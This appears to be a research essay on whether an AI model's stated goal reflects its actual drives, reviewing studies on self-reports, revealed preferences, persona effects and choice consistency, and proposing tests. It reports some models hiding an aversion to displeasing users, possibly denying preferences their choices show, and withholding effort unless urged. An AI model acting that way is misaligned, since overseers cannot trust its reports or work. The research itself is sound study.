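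Shard theory is a hypothesis, and its definition gives no rule for deciding whether two influences are two shards or one shard that responds to two situations. One rival account, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), explains changes in behaviour by social norms. People behave differently with friends, family and colleagues because different things are appropriate in each setting. The paper models human decisions as a kind of pattern completion, much like a language model predicting what comes next. On this account, one process could make a chatbot rude in a comedy script and polite at a help desk.

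### The argument for doubting a single stated goal

The case against taking a stated goal at face value has three premises:

1. The report comes from a process trained to speak coherently.
2. That process has only partial access to the system's drives.
3. Training rewards coherent accounts.

An AI system's report that it has one goal is weak evidence that it is unified, as is a split-brain patient's statement that she feels like one person. We have reason to expect that a system with several drives would report a single goal about as often as a system with one drive.

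### Speaking as one character

Language models learn from human writing, in which each author usually writes as one "I", and developers then train them to answer as one assistant. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) call this default character the Assistant persona. A prompt can replace it with a persona that has very different preferences. A statement such as "my goal is to help you" therefore describes the character the model is producing at the time, and it may not hold under another prompt.

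Models can also write about similar subjects but act differently. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, told 20 models that they had free time and could write about anything. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention. When the models had web search and a command line instead, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

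However, models don't always rank their values clearly. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, drawing the pairs from 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in between 48 and 100 per cent of comparisons. Asking "What is your goal?" presupposes that there is one, just as asking P.S. why he chose the shovel presupposed that he knew, so part of the apparent unity may come from the question.

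### Reporting a learned disposition

The second premise faces the strongest counter-evidence. Lindsey describes experiments in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risk-seeking decisions, then asked them to describe how they choose between two lotteries. The models answered "risk-seeking", although nobody had trained them to describe themselves.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for each attribute. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved their reports. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from a common theory of what people care about, which is how Nisbett and Wilson explained many correct human reports.

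An accurate self-description need not come from looking inward, though. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small adjustment to a model's weights can produce such descriptions, and that adding a single pattern to its activations reproduces the full effect. If that pattern makes everything related to risk more prominent, the model could both choose the gamble and write "risk-seeking", without the words depending on the choice. This explanation fits Betley's result better than Plunkett's, because making one concept more prominent would not enable a model to report a set of random weights.

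The same study concludes that what the models learn about themselves is domain-specific, so a model that correctly reports one disposition may miss another. The researchers had also recently trained the models to have the dispositions they asked about, which probably made those dispositions easier to report than unplanned drives.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people claim to have, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, but Wang and colleagues object that the choices it used to measure revealed preferences were hypothetical, such as whether to divert a trolley.

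Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared the goals that models stated with the goals that best explained their medical decisions. For each case, the model estimated the probability *p* that a patient was ill. In a separate conversation it diagnosed illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. Ignoring deferral, a model that consistently minimises the expected cost of its mistakes should diagnose illness when

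*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN),

where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of missing an illness. Suppose a model reports that missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. It should then diagnose illness whenever *p* is above 20 per cent. If it waits until *p* is above 50 per cent, its decisions treat the two mistakes as equally bad, whatever it reports.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models' decisions were largely but not perfectly consistent, and all the models described poorly the costs that best explained those decisions. The comparison relies on the models' own probability estimates, which are also self-reports, but obtaining the estimates in other ways did not change the results significantly. Newer models may do better, but a model can evidently follow a fairly consistent objective and describe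 it badly.

### What training rewards

The third premise has the least direct evidence. Wang and colleagues made models choose between two questions and then answer the one they chose. The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that training stopped models from openly flattering users but left a hidden aversion to displeasing them.

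If so, training changed what the models wrote more than what they chose, which is roughly what the third premise requires. But Wang and colleagues could not test this explanation, because they could not compare the models with versions from before that training.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) give another example that fits the premise. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They write that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly, but don't report how often it does. None of these studies tests whether training favours describing one goal over honestly describing several. The many "depends" answers in Mahajan and colleagues' study suggest that training can also favour hedging.

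The argument is therefore strongest for drives that nobody deliberately trained in. A model's report can be quite good evidence about a disposition that researchers have just instilled.

### Consistent choices and several drives

A stated goal would be more credible if the system's choices independently looked like the pursuit of one goal. Mazeika and colleagues looked for this kind of consistency by asking 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property.

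One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in one out of four sets of three. In the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also gave each outcome *x* an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* was

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

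where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap between two averages equals the square root below it, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer they valued most more than 60 per cent of the time.

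Wang and colleagues found a similar trend when models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 for questions. Some weaker models, however, strongly favoured either the first or the second option presented. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and a non-significant −0.25 for work tasks.

A perfectly consistent ranking does not show that an AI system has only one drive. The formula that Morris and colleagues used for choosing homes combines nine separate concerns, yet it never produces a cycle as long as the weights on those concerns stay the same. Consistent choices show that a model's drives, however many it has, combine in a stable way in the test setting. Shard theory predicts that the balance between drives will change with the setting, so researchers have to test models in different settings.

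### The same choice in a different setting

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. They put the same questions in a neutral prompt, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. In one experiment the models chose between countries on traits such as "better vibes" or life expectancy. The choices shifted significantly in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons between two settings, when chance alone would produce about 5 per cent at the usual threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with shifts in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least, with 15.

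In another experiment, the models kept roughly the same ranking of broad kinds of outcome, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. All five models favoured countries in the Global South more than their average in the video script, and countries in the Global North more than their average in the neutral prompt. A neutral question is therefore one more setting, and the answer to it may not show a model's average view.

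Other work supports this. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the statements that models had to choose between and found that the models were less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had suggested, and that reasoning mattered more for coherence than scale did. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested five models' attitudes to risk in realistic scenarios. Most were almost always neutral, but Anthropic's Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in 6 of 14 scenarios, so it would be wrong about many of them if it described itself as either cautious or neutral.

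Shard theory predicts these shifts, but so does Leibo and colleagues' account. A person with a single aim, such as pleasing readers, would also write differently for a newspaper and a video. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need cases in which pleasing the audience and following the supposed drive lead to different choices.

### Scattered errors

Mistakes offer another way to look for a hidden goal, since a system that pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually had models attempt each question at least 30 times and then divided the error into two parts:

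error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it always chooses the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that scatters between attempts. Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence as variance divided by total error. In a made-up example, one model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, and a better model has 0.02 of each. The total error falls from 0.10 to 0.04, but incoherence rises from 10 to 50 per cent.

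The models' errors became less coherent the longer the models reasoned. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' results, because choosing between two short descriptions is very different from finishing a long task. A system can have a clear goal and still fail to reach it. The scatter is also poor evidence for several drives. A shard should respond in much the same way whenever the same situation returns, but the scatter came from chance in the models' sampling and, on some tests, from changes to the examples in the prompt. It does count against the idea that one wrong goal lies behind most of the mistakes.

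### Preferences that do not motivate

A consistent ranking might not reflect a drive at all. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first worked out which outcomes seven models ranked high and low. The rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. A panel of three language models, which did not know what was at stake, compared pairs of entries:

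| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| The prompt urges the model to do its best, or does not | 76.8% |
| The prompt calls the model "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause, or the prompt names no cause | 40.5% |

The models did better work when they were simply asked for effort, so they had not already been doing their best. They also wrote worse entries when the sponsor would fund harmful causes, which shows that they took the funding into account. Yet offering a model the outcomes it ranked highest made no reliable difference to its work. Much of what these rankings measure may therefore not be a drive. A stated goal may not reflect a drive either, since a model could state it consistently and never work harder for it.

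### Lessons from the split-brain dispute

D.D.C. could answer about things on either side but could not compare them, so smooth control of action is weak evidence of how far the processing behind it has combined. Gilg and colleagues found something comparable in the language model Gemma-3-27B, where a pattern of activity tracked how strongly the model favoured a task. Adding this pattern to the model's activity on the text of one task and subtracting it on the text of the other raised how often the model chose the first task from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent.

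Gilg and colleagues had found the pattern using the Assistant persona, but it also controlled the choices of other personas, including an "evil" one whose preferences ran slightly opposite to the Assistant's. The personas seem to share part of the mechanism for choosing but rank the options differently. The researchers found no clear set of preferences that stayed the same under every persona. An observer who sees an AI system make well-controlled choices could therefore be wrong to infer that it has one lasting goal.

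BT's remaining centimetre of splenium, by contrast, shows that a thin connection can be enough for integration. Similarly, a system with only partial access to its drives could still report them well, if the little that gets through includes what the report needs. This is more plausible because a tiny weight adjustment let models describe their own dispositions. The second premise therefore cannot settle the matter without tests of the reports themselves.

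A stated goal may also come to guide behaviour, as it may have for the patient who said he was going for a Coke. A goal that a language model has written down stays in the text it continues, so it can affect what the model does next. The evidence that it does is mixed. When Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own ranking of 16 values as an instruction, the models' choices rarely matched their rankings better, and the Claude models' choices matched worse. But the researchers cite a study in which similar instructions improved the match by about 23 per cent with three values and 4 per cent with six. One simple goal might guide behaviour better than a long list, but probably only while it remains in the conversation.

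### A fair test

A fair test should begin with systems whose drives the researchers know. They could train one group of models to choose the cheapest option for every purchase, and a second group to choose the cheapest option when booking travel and the fastest delivery when ordering supplies. They would then ask both groups what they aim for when they choose. If models in both groups named a single aim equally often, researchers could not use that answer to tell how many drives a model had.

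The next step is to adapt the flashed-picture experiment to AI systems made up of several copies of a model with separate conversations, since a single language model has nothing like a visual half-field. One copy might buy things while another answers the user's questions. Researchers could tell only the buying copy about a reward for using a certain supplier, then see whether its purchases changed and whether the answering copy reported the change. They could then let the copies exchange short notes, starting with a single word, to find out how little communication is enough for an accurate report.

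Researchers could use Gilg and colleagues' pattern to strengthen a single model's preference for one topic, then ask the model which topics it prefers. They should first run the same procedure with a scrambled pattern of the same strength, as Eftekharizadeh recommends. Eftekharizadeh also fixed each analysis before looking at the final results and ran it only once, because a researcher who keeps changing the measure will eventually find one that seems to work.

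Each choice should appear in several settings, and the models should have to carry out what they choose. The researchers should record these choices in separate conversations from the reports, so that a stated goal cannot influence the behaviour it is supposed to describe. The question about goals should allow "it depends" as an answer. Another model that sees only the tasks should also guess the first model's aims, like Nisbett and Wilson's observers. The main results would then have fairly clear meanings:

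| Choices across settings | Report | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| One aim fits them all | One goal | The report is accurate, though an outsider might have guessed it |
| Different aims fit different settings | One goal | The report misses at least one drive, or describes one broader aim |
| Different aims fit different settings | A different aim for each setting | The model has useful access to its drives |
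| Choices change to fit the report after the model has made it | One goal | The stated goal has begun to guide behaviour |

Success with drives that researchers planted might not carry over to drives that arose from ordinary training. Researchers could check this using the results of Wang and colleagues, who let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even at the same length. The difference was larger in more capable models, and the developers' aims don't easily explain it.

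A model that chooses the shorter list when the user has offered the choice breaks no instruction, so this habit does not make its claim to be helpful false. But the tendency is measurable, and probably nobody planned it. Researchers could ask each model whether it would favour the shorter version, and for which tasks, then compare its answers with its choices. If a model accurately described its planted shopping habits but not its aversion to tedium, the accuracy of its reports about planted drives would be a poor guide to the accuracy of its reports about other drives.
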